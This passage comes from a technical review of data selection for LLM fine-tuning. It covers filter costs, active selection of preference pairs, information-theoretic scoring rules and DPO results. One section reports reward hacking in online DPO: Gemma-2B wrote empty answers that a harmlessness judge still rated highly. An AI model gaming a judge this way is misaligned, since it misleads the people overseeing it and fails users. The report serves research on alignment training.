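| Dolly (15,000) | $5.20 | $3.70 | $9.98 | $32.07 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | $15.60 | $12.66 | $33.80 | $111.15 |
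| FLAN (88,000) | $28.60 | $21.46 | $57.20 | $188.20 |
| Evol-Instruct (200,000) | $216 | $50 | $130 | $427 |

These figures do not include training on the selected examples. If training cost is proportional to the number of examples, selecting 10,000 Dolly examples with AlpaGasus and training on them costs $7.17, more than the $5.20 it costs to train on the whole pool. Training on a random 10,000 costs $3.47. Choosing fewer examples does not make selection much cheaper, because a filter still has to score the entire pool.

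Selection can still pay for itself if a team trains many models on the same subset. Training on 5% of Alpaca saves $14.82 a run, so the team recovers Cherry's $111.15 cost after eight runs. Superfiltering, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reduces the cost of computing Cherry's IFD score by using a small model. In the tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, it processed 52,002 examples in about an hour on four GPUs, while answer divergence took 1.8 hours. Superfiltering also beat random selection on all three pools with both models.

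Computing time rises steeply with larger pools. Xia and colleagues needed about a week to select 50,000 examples with ZIP. They abandoned another filter, Nuggets, because it would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs.

For a project that pays people to label data, the money that filtering saves on training is trivial. Training a 7B model on all of Alpaca costs as much as 12 crowd comparisons, at the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimated.

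### Filters that can save labels

AlpaGasus, Cherry, length selection and the full version of DEITA can score an example only after its answer has been written, so they reduce the amount of training but not the number of labels needed. AlpaGasus can replace some human checking, since an earlier project had relied on people to find Alpaca's bad examples. But when Chen and colleagues applied it to Dolly, they kept only 2,996 of 15,000 human-written demonstrations. Even at a minimum price of about 50p each, the roughly 12,000 they discarded would have cost about £6,000.

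GRAPE would raise the cost of human labelling if people wrote all the answers, because it keeps only one of about three per prompt. It makes sense when models write the answers or when existing datasets already contain several for each prompt.

Answer divergence and DEITA's complexity score can both save labels, because neither needs human-written answers. Answer divergence uses only prompts and the model's own answers, and DEITA's scoring model predicts complexity from the prompt. A project could collect 50,000 unanswered prompts, score them and pay people to answer the best 1,000. It could instead cluster the prompts by topic and take some from each group, which would cost very little.

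The evidence for this use is indirect because the pools in these experiments already had answers. Used alone, DEITA's complexity score beat random selection on MT-Bench by 0.43 points with the better pool and 0.64 with the weaker one. Those gains are useful, but both filters tend to pick prompts that are demanding or have many possible answers, and people may need longer to answer them well. If they take twice as long, a label-efficiency ratio of 2 saves no money.

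## Choosing which comparisons to label

Most filters for demonstrations score answers that somebody has already written. With preference comparisons, a project can choose which pairs to label before paying for any labels, because a language model writes the answers cheaply and people only judge them. If a model writes ten answers to each of 500 prompts, there are 45 possible pairs per prompt and 22,500 in total. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per crowd comparison, $2,000 would cover about 7% of them.

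Active selection means choosing, before labelling, the comparisons likely to be most useful. The idea has a sound basis in statistics, and several studies with simulated annotators report that it reduces the number of labels needed. In other recent tests, it showed no advantage over random selection.

### The selection loop

Most active methods repeat the same steps:

1. Draw a set of prompts and have the language model write several answers to each.
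2. Score every possible pair of answers by how useful its label should be.
3. Send the highest-scoring pairs to annotators.
4. Train the reward model on the new labels, or train the language model on them directly with DPO.
5. Return to the first step with the updated model, and stop when the label budget runs out.

The random baseline replaces the scoring in step 2 with a random draw and leaves everything else unchanged.

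Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, ran this loop with 500 new prompts and between 125 and 1,000 labelled pairs per round. Their best methods worked better with small batches, since each choice then relied on a more up-to-date reward model. Retraining took only a few minutes, even with 10,000 labels, because their reward model was a small network that took a language model's internal representation of each answer as its input.

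Small batches are less convenient for people, because a project that bought 1,500 labels in batches of 125 would have to stop and retrain 12 times while its annotators waited. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) therefore studies a single-round version, in which the project generates many answers, chooses all the pairs at once and sends them out for labeling. This is easier to organize, but the project has to choose every pair before it sees any labels.

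### Why a close call is informative

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the most informative label about a score difference comes from a pair with equal scores. Let z be the true difference between the scores of answers A and B, and let p = σ(z) be the chance that a person prefers A. The label y is 1 if the person chooses A and 0 otherwise. Its log-probability is

log L = y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

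The slope of this expression with respect to z is y − p. It measures how strongly the label pushes the estimate of z up or down. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity, is the average of the squared slope. The slope is 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p, so

I(z) = p · (1 − p)² + (1 − p) · p² = p(1 − p)

The information from one comparison, p(1 − p), is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95. One close comparison therefore gives roughly as much information about its score difference as five clear ones.

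| Score difference | Chance of preferring the better answer | Information per label | Labels needed to match 100 labels on a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |

The information gained from a label falls slowly at first as the score difference grows. A pair with a difference of 1 is almost as informative as an exact tie, so a selection rule mainly needs to avoid obvious comparisons. Shen and colleagues compare these to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

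A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has labelled, so it matters what the two answers in a pair differ in. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of numbers that represents the answer and η is the list of weights to learn. With Δφ as the difference between the two answers' features, the information from one comparison becomes a matrix. Liu and colleagues give it in their survey of RLHF:

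I(pair) = p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ

The best comparisons to label are between answers that are fairly close in score but very different in content. Two nearly identical answers also have close scores, but their Δφ is close to zero, so the label barely changes the reward model.

### Closeness and epistemic uncertainty

A reward model may predict 50% because it has been trained on too few relevant labels, or because people are evenly split between the two answers. More labels help only in the first case. The uncertainty that more labels would remove is called epistemic uncertainty.

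Training several reward models on the same labels can separate the two cases. Suppose one reward model gives answer A in a pair a 90% chance of winning, and another gives it 10%. For a second pair, both models give answer A a 50% chance. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so a rule based only on the average would rate them equally useful to label. But only a label on the first pair would show which model is wrong, because the models agree on the second.

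The information-gain score makes this distinction. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use it in the form

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

where H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of a label in bits. For the pair on which the models disagree, the entropy of the average prediction is 1 bit. Each model on its own is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. For the pair on which both models predict 50%, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

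This is consistent with the earlier calculation, because p(1 − p) measures how much information one label gives about a score difference, regardless of what is already known. After 1,000 labels on a tied pair, the next label has the same Fisher information as the first, but little is left to learn about that pair.

### The main scoring rules

| Rule | How it chooses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
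| Predictive entropy | Pairs with a predicted chance closest to 50% | Keeps choosing pairs on which people are evenly split |
| Ensemble disagreement | Pairs on which several reward models' predictions vary most | Requires several models, which may share the same errors |
| Information gain | Pairs whose label should best distinguish between plausible reward models | Requires a realistic set of plausible models |
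| D-optimal design | The set of pairs with the most information in total across all features | Depends on having good features |
| Thompson sampling | The favourite answers of two plausible reward models | Learns little about the ranking of weak answers |
| Largest difference | Pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward | Chooses obvious comparisons once the predictions are accurate |

D-optimal design comes from the statistical theory of experiments. It adds up the information matrices of all the pairs in a batch and chooses the batch whose sum has the largest determinant:

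score(batch) = det( Σ p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ )

Suppose answers have just two features, accuracy and tone, and all the available pairs are ties. A batch of two pairs that both differ by one unit in accuracy gives the matrix [0.5, 0; 0, 0], whose determinant is 0 because it contains no information about tone. A batch with one pair that differs by one unit in accuracy and another that differs by one unit in tone gives [0.25, 0; 0, 0.25], whose determinant is 0.0625. The rule therefore selects the varied batch. A "past-aware" version adds the information from earlier labels to avoid collecting the same information again.

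Finding the best batch exactly would mean checking an enormous number of combinations, so Shen and colleagues estimate how much each pair contributes to the determinant and take the pairs with the largest contributions. For φ they use the last layer of the reward model, assuming that the reward is close to a weighted sum of that layer's outputs. Liu and colleagues caution that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks.

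Thompson sampling instead concentrates labels on answers that might be the best, which also makes it a way to explore during online training. It draws two reward models at random from those that fit the labels so far, takes the candidate answer that each model scores highest, and asks a person to compare the two answers.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorems about active selection give different guarantees, and all rely on assumptions that language models satisfy only roughly. Results for Thompson sampling typically bound regret, the total loss from showing people answers worse than the best one. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the method samples from a correct distribution over reward models, regret grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, so the average loss per comparison shrinks.

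Guarantees for D-optimal and similar designs usually concern the worst case. According to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026), earlier error bounds typically shrink in proportion to d/√T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of labels. Halving such a bound takes four times as many labels, however hard the problem is.

Zhao and Jun argue that these designs can waste labels because they consider only how uncertain a score difference is. Suppose the plausible range for one pair's score difference is 1 to 5, and for another pair it is −0.5 to 1. A rule based on width chooses the pair with the wider range, although its better answer is already known. Their greedy rule instead chooses the pair with the largest value of

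half the width of the range − |estimated score difference|

This difference is 2 − 3 = −1 for the pair with the wider range and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the other, so the rule chooses the second pair, whose order is still in doubt.

They prove that this can make a large difference in a simple case. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small score difference ε and the rest with a difference of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε² labels to put every pair in the right order, while a width-based rule needs about d/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is about 200 labels against 10,000. They designed this case to favour their rule, so it doesn't show how many labels a typical project would save.

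A second algorithm has a guarantee for any set of pairs, and the main term in the number of labels it needs is close to the theoretical minimum. The proof assumes that the reward is exactly a weighted sum of known features and that no pair is an exact tie. It also requires labels that did not influence which pairs were chosen, so the algorithm ends by collecting a new label for every pair it selected in its main phase.

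Putting every pair in the right order may also be the wrong goal. If 51% of people prefer one answer, a model that gives the other loses very little, but establishing the order with confidence takes thousands of labels. Han and colleagues instead ask how the choice of pairs affects the final DPO-trained model. They prove that its shortfall from the best possible model, measured by the RLHF objective, is at most

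(constant / n) · trace( F · Σ⁺ )

where n is the number of labels. The matrix F measures how strongly each direction in the model's parameters affects the answers it gives, and Σ measures how well the chosen pairs cover those directions. (Σ⁺ is its inverse, or the closest equivalent if it has none.) They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method of learning from the labels can avoid this dependence. If one way of choosing pairs has half the trace of another, it needs about half as many labels for the same guarantee.

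The proof assumes that the best model is among those training can reach, DPO has a single best solution, and the chosen pairs cover every relevant direction. The ideal choice of pairs also depends on the model that training is meant to find, so Han and colleagues use the starting model instead. This substitute works less well the further training moves the model from its starting point.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, choose pairs of answers using gradients, the directions in which training would move the model's weights. They score each pair by how much the two answers' gradients differ, giving less weight to directions that earlier labels have covered, and label the pairs with high scores. They prove that this score bounds the error in the estimated reward difference between the two answers. The proof is for very wide, fully connected networks, but they argue that the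 conclusion extends to transformers, the design that language models use. Their experiments also compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers to save memory.

### Results with simulated annotators

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues introduced one of the first active methods for DPO in 2024. They first chose the prompts on which the language model's answers were most unpredictable. From these, they chose the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implicit reward (the score that DPO derives from the model's own probabilities), which is almost the opposite of choosing pairs with nearly equal scores.

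The reason to prefer large gaps is that a model learns a lot when its confident predictions are wrong. If the model gives answer A a 95% chance of winning, the slope from the earlier derivation has a size of 0.95 when the person chooses B and 0.05 when the person chooses A. If the model's 95% predictions are right 95% of the time, the average size is 0.095, compared with 0.5 for a close call. The average for confident pairs reaches 0.5 only if those predictions are no better than chance. The rule can therefore help early in training, when many confident predictions are wrong, but should help less as the model improves.

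Lin and colleagues saw this pattern when they tested the method. It did well in the first round on Llama-2-7B and then fell behind random selection, but it performed well on Gemma-2B.

*ActiveDPO* did better than random selection. In each round, the researchers drew 1,000 prompts, had the model write three answers to each, and chose 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs for labelling. They tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions. With the same number of labels, models trained on pairs chosen by *ActiveDPO* generally received higher average rewards than those trained with the other methods. The main exception was Llama-2-7B on summaries, where all the methods produced about the same rewards by the last round.

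The same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results, on only 100 prompts per task, so people might not have liked the answers any better.

In another experiment in the same paper, Lin and colleagues trained two copies of Gemma-2B on different demonstrations, then trained both on each of three sets of comparisons. The set that gave one copy its best win rate gave the other its worst. Labels chosen by active selection for one model may therefore be less useful if a project later switches to another.

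Shen and colleagues evaluated the reward model instead of a trained language model. They compared seven scoring rules against random selection, using answers from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing reward model simulated the annotator. They tested whether the new reward model ranked 500 answers to each test prompt in the same order as the annotator, and how good its top choice was. The two D-optimal rules did best and were the most stable over five runs. The paper reports learning curves but no label-efficiency ratio.

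Comparing answers to different prompts also improved efficiency in most cases, and it helped the entropy rule most. A simulated annotator can make these comparisons easily because it scores every answer, but people may find it harder to judge, for example, whether a recipe is better than a poem.

The largest claimed saving comes from a simulation without any language model. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) gave 100 items hidden scores and tried to recover them from noisy comparisons. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from Swiss-system chess tournaments, where players with similar results meet in each round. It pairs items to make p(1 − p) as large as possible and stops when no informative pairs remain. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The standard approach, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs,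 needed more than 17,500, or at least seven times as many, to do better.

This ratio is unlikely to carry over to language models. With 2,500 comparisons among 100 items, each item appears in 50. A language model can produce an almost unlimited number of answers, so a project would rarely compare the same one 50 times. The reward model must also predict scores for new answers, which the simulation did not test.

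Han and colleagues' single-round method also did well in tests on real language models. From 1,000 prompts with two answers each, they chose 175 comparisons to train GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. The model achieved higher rewards than one trained on the first 175 comparisons in the pool, for the same amount of movement away from its starting point. On Anthropic's data, Pythia-2.8B had a higher win rate when trained on their selection than on an arbitrary selection of the same size. But the two budgets they reported in detail were 80,400 and 96,480 comparisons, or 50% and 60% of the pool, so this experiment is a poor guide for a project that can label only 1,500.

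### Random selection in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent comparison between an active rule and random selection. It uses online DPO, in which the model being trained writes new answers throughout training and learns from comparisons between them. The active rule follows that of Muldrew and colleagues.

They tested three goals: harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions. The models were Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers in the dataset. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small older reward model, to GPT-5, and included Beaver, which specializes in safety, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork project. In each setting, the same judge supplied the training labels and compared the trained model's answers with those of the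 fine-tuned starting model. The researchers also tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check that the models had not lost other abilities.

Each training run had 625 steps with 64 examples per step. The model trained on each example four times, so each run used about 10,000 labelled comparisons. The results below are averages over three runs, given with the range of outcomes.

| Goal, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random (points) | Benchmark change, active (points) |
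|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.4 | −9.5 |
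| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate. Across all 27 combinations of goal, model and judge, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. With Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model, random selection had the higher win rate when any of the three versions of GPT-5 was the judge. The active win rates in those cases were between 49% and 52%, so training on actively chosen comparisons barely improved the model.

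Active selection beat random selection by more than 3 points in only five of the 27 combinations. In all five, the models trained with random selection had also lost at least 9 points of benchmark accuracy on average. Results varied widely between runs, so a typical cause was probably that one run in three collapsed while the others went normally.

A collapse is an extreme form of reward hacking. Gemma-2B trained with the Beaver judge wrote shorter and shorter answers. By step 500 it gave empty answers to each of 16 test prompts, yet its win rate was above 70%, presumably because an empty answer can't be harmful. When asked what naphthalene does, Llama-3.2-3B trained with the DeBERTa judge replied with a remark about a rigged election.

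Active selection prevented such collapses for Gemma-2B on harmlessness. Random selection lowered the model's benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points with Beaver as the judge and by 12.4 points with DeBERTa, while active selection left it almost unchanged. But active selection did not prevent every collapse. On instruction following with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods, and Llama-3.2-3B collapsed under active selection with DeBERTa as the judge but not under random selection. The average loss exceeded 9 points in six combinations with random selection and in three with active selection.

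Human annotators would probably reject an empty or irrelevant answer, so this benefit may not matter to a project that uses human labels. None of the models collapsed when GPT-5 or its smaller versions did the judging.

Active selection was also slower. Each cycle of choosing comparisons and training on them took 181 seconds with it and 9 seconds without it, a 20.2-fold difference. This is a serious drawback when a reward model supplies free labels, but a minor one when people do the labelling. Even at $4 an hour for the GPU, the extra 172 seconds would cost about 19 cents, less than the price of a single crowd comparison. The stronger objection is that this rule did not reduce the number of labels needed.

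The study's main limitation is that it tested only one selection rule. Because that rule selects pairs with large differences in reward, the results are not evidence against D-optimal design, *ActiveDPO* or choosing pairs with similar rewards. The rule also cannot rank pairs at the start of training, when the model is identical to its reference model and every implicit reward is therefore zero.

Oh and colleagues also note that they used only two datasets and no model larger than 7 billion parameters. They compared the methods at the end of training rather than at several smaller budgets, so an early advantage for active selection could have disappeared by the time both methods had used 10,000 labels.

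### Labels from a crowd

All of these results come from simulated annotators. Zhou and Biyik ran tests with human labels, but on simulated robots rather than language models. An annotator compares two short clips of a robot walking, handling a pen or moving through a maze, and a small reward model learns from the choices. Each method started with eight labels and chose 60 more pairs to label from a pool of 150,000.

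The study compared five ways of representing uncertainty about the reward model, each with active selection by information gain and with random selection. The simulated annotator preferred the clip with the higher true reward but made mistakes in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. The table shows how much active selection improved prediction of held-out labels, averaged over the course of learning.

| Way of representing uncertainty | Gain from active selection | p-value |
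|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five reward models | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the weights of the last layer | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Zhou and Biyik's method (a Kalman filter) | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection helped significantly with three of the five methods. The ensemble gained the most, but it still did not predict the labels as well as Zhou and Biyik's method, for which active selection made little difference. With entropy or disagreement as the scoring rule instead of information gain, active selection no longer helped either of the two most accurate methods.

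Zhou and Biyik then repeated the test with human labels that an earlier project had crowdsourced. None of the five methods did better with active selection than with random selection, and none predicted the labels well. They had designed their method for one annotator, and they suggest that the crowd workers had conflicting preferences, which a single reward model cannot represent.

Conflicting preferences are a particular problem for rules that select close comparisons. Suppose half the annotators would choose answer A 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. Overall, their choices split evenly, and buying more labels won't change that, so an entropy rule would keep choosing this pair. A rule based on information gain should avoid this, but only if the set of reward models includes one that fits the divided annotators.

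The experiment cannot show whether disagreement between people was the cause. Each person may also have been inconsistent or judged the clips by something other than the true reward. Testing several people separately, with enough labels from each, would help distinguish these explanations.

Choosing annotators as well as comparisons might recover some of the lost efficiency. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each annotator a reliability β, so that the chance of preferring A is σ(βz). The information in a label is then β² · p(1 − p). In a close comparison, an annotator with a β of 1 provides four times as much information as one with a β of 0.5. But a project must first use some labels to estimate each annotator's reliability, and someone with unusual but consistent preferences may look unreliable.

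### What could reconcile the results

The favourable and unfavourable results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different rules. The rule that failed in Oh and colleagues' experiments resembles the one that did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B in *ActiveDPO*. None of these studies tested D-optimal design or the *ActiveDPO* rule under Oh and colleagues' conditions.

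The number of labels probably also matters. *ActiveDPO* labelled 50 comparisons per round, while Oh and colleagues compared models after about 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 will include most of the important kinds of comparison, whereas one of 50 can easily miss some. Lin and colleagues themselves expect selection methods to perform more similarly on noisy data and with larger models.

Another explanation, from Oh and colleagues, is that modern models already know so much, and write such varied answers, that almost any comparison is useful. This can't be the full explanation, because active selection in *ActiveDPO* still helped Qwen3-4B, which is newer than most of the models in Oh and colleagues' study. They did not test the explanation directly, for example by making the candidate answers less varied.

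A slightly more accurate reward model may also fail to produce a better final model. Shen and colleagues measured only the reward model. When Zhou and Biyik used their learned reward models to train robot controllers, the controllers performed about equally well whichever active method had chosen the comparisons.

A fair test would compare random selection with D-optimal design and *ActiveDPO* on the same current language model, at several budgets between 100 and 10,000 labels. Several people would label the comparisons, and a separate group would judge the results. Running each method three times with 1,500 labels per run would take 13,500 comparisons and cost about $17,600 at $1.30 each, excluding the final evaluation.

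## Close comparisons or clear ones

Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons are most informative when the two answers are nearly equal in quality. Much recent work on DPO instead recommends pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Researchers report improvements from both approaches, sometimes on the same dataset. They disagree partly because they measure the gap between two answers in different ways.

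### Observed, predicted and implicit gaps

The quality gap in a comparison is how much better the preferred answer is than the rejected one. There are three common ways to estimate it:

- **Observed gap:** the difference between the grades that people or a judge model give the two answers. A project learns it only by paying for labels.
- **Predicted gap:** the difference between a reward model's scores, r(x, A) − r(x, B). A project can compute it before labelling.
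- **Implicit gap:** the difference between the scores that DPO derives from the language model's own probabilities.

With A as the preferred answer and B as the rejected one, the implicit gap is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss:

g = β · [ log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)) ]

A negative g means training has moved the model toward the rejected answer. Before labelling, developers can compute the size of g but not its sign, because they don't yet know which answer people prefer.

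These invented pairs show how far the measures can diverge:

| Preferred answer / rejected answer | Observed gap | Predicted gap | Implicit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct date in one line / wrong date in a neat essay | 3.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Clear recipe / slightly less clear recipe | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal to help a burglar / instructions for a burglary | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Of the three pairs, the one about the date has the largest observed gap and the lowest implicit gap. Teams that select for large observed gaps and teams that select for low implicit gaps would both choose it, but the first would call it clear and the second difficult.

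### The case for close comparisons

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, ranked pairs by implicit gap before collecting labels. Labelling pairs with small gaps generally worked better than labelling pairs with large gaps or pairs chosen at random. They also recommend using more of the labelling budget in early rounds than in later ones.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use the slope of the DPO loss to justify selecting pairs with small reward gaps. The update from a pair is proportional to σ(−g), where g is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. This factor is 0.5 when g is 0 and 0.12 when g is 2, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin changes the model little.

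They computed g with a Llama-3-8B model already trained with DPO, and kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest g in each of four datasets. They used these pairs to train a 2-billion-parameter reward model and, separately, to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers, and the language model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

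| Dataset | Reward model: random 10% | Lowest-gap 10% | All pairs | DPO: random 10% | Lowest-gap 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 68.8% | 70.6% | 70.1% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 71.9% | 75.9% | 78.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 70.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 73.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

The lowest-gap pairs beat the random ones in all eight tests. The DPO gains are only about 1 point each, so chance could explain any one of them on a benchmark with 805 prompts, but they are consistent.

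The method reduces training but not labelling, because the sign of g is unknown until someone has labelled the pair. Its justification concerns pairs with g near zero, but Qi and colleagues rank by the signed value, which puts the most negative gaps first. The update is even larger for those pairs (0.88 when g is −2), and some may be mislabelled.

### The case for clear comparisons

Labels on close comparisons are often wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the worse answer 38% of the time when the two scores differ by 0.5, but only 5% when they differ by 3. DPO has no mechanism for identifying which labels are mistakes.

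Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, go further and argue that the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers can matter more than the quality of either. They hypothesize that a model can learn from a preferred answer that is no better than what it already writes, if the rejected answer is worse. SFT on the preferred answers would not help the model and might harm it, but DPO on the pairs can raise it above the level of the preferred answers.

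They first tested this by counting bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Training on the reversed preference reduced the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings in both answers left it close to the original, at 6.1.

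The result is consistent with a formula that Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived for the model that minimizes the DPO loss. If π_w is the distribution of preferred answers and π_l that of rejected ones, and the two answers in each pair are independent, then

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β) · π₀(y | x)

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model starts out giving each half the time. If one makes up 60% of the preferred answers and 40% of the rejected ones, the ratio is 1.5 for that answer and 0.67 for the other. With β at 0.1, the formula raises both ratios to the tenth power, so the odds become about 3,300 to 1. Real training stops well before this point, but the formula shows how DPO can turn a small difference into one far larger than any in the preferred answers.

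In a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through SFT but not preference training. In the usual recipe for this model, strong models answer 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o grades the answers, which costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used a small model's answer as the preferred one and a still smaller model's answer as the rejected one, with no judge. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

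| Training data | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original data, graded by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The best pair of small models performed as well as the expensive method without any purchased labels. GPT-4o graded the same pairs and agreed 80.5% of the time with the assumption that the larger model's answer was better.

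Geng and colleagues built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o grade samples of the answers from 1 to 5. Performance after DPO rose with the average difference in grade between the paired models' answers until that difference reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. The preferred and rejected answers were both much better than Tülu's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

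Geng and colleagues also prove a simple version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and α is the cosine of the angle between it and the ideal direction. Accuracy is 1 − arccos(α)/π, so two teachers with α at 0.3 and 0.1 are right 60% and 53% of the time, and a student with α at 0.6 is right 70% of the time. Training moves the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one. This improves the student, given enough dimensions and suitable training settings, if

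(α_better − α_worse) · (1 − α_student²) − α_student · overlap > 0

The first term is 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128. The overlap measures how much the training direction reinforces the student's existing errors. In high dimensions, the overlap is close to zero for most pairs of teachers, so even two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. But language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may overlap more than those of randomly chosen teachers.

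*Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used delta learning on a large scale. It took answers that no longer provided a useful training signal on their own and paired them with even worse ones.

### Selective DPO and difficult examples

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, also recommend clear comparisons, but they measure clarity with nearly the same quantity that Qi and colleagues use. Their method, Selective DPO, splits a labelled dataset in half, trains a copy of the model on each half, and uses each copy to compute the DPO loss, −log σ(g), on the half it has not seen. It does this for three different splits and averages each pair's three losses. A low or negative g gives a high loss, so Selective DPO drops broadly the same pairs that Qi and colleagues would keep.

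On UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues kept the half of the preference pairs with the lowest losses and trained on them from easy to difficult. Across their experiments, this method, Selective DPO, raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9–16% compared with standard DPO. Most of the benefit came from dropping the difficult pairs, since training on the easy ones in random order worked about as well.

Wrong labels do not seem to be the main problem with the difficult pairs. When the researchers reversed the labels on the most difficult 40%, performance still fell once training reached them. They think these comparisons are beyond the model's capacity. This fits their finding that larger models did best with more of the data, from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

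Gao and colleagues' results conflict with Qi and colleagues', even though both teams ran DPO on UltraFeedback and tested the models on AlpacaEval 2. One of Qi and colleagues' baselines, which they call SDPO, appears to be Selective DPO. When it selected 10% of the data for DPO, it did no better than random selection on any of the four datasets. But Gao and colleagues kept at least half of their data, and the easiest 10% may contain little for a model to learn. The teams also used different models to measure difficulty. A pair that is close for a finished, aligned model may be a subtle but valid comparison, whereas one that a half-trained copy gets wrong may be too hard for the model in training.

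Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, propose a way to combine the two positions. They look for pairs that are clear to a reward model but close for the language model:

alignment potential = |reward model's gap| − |implicit gap|

Using absolute values helps keep mislabelled pairs from ranking too high. In one example, a reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the language model scored the right one 5.5 higher. Subtracting the signed gaps gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average for that calculation, so the mislabelled pair looks extremely valuable. With absolute values, the result is 0.7, below the corresponding average of 1.3. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B did better when trained on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential than on the same number chosen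 at random or by either gap alone.

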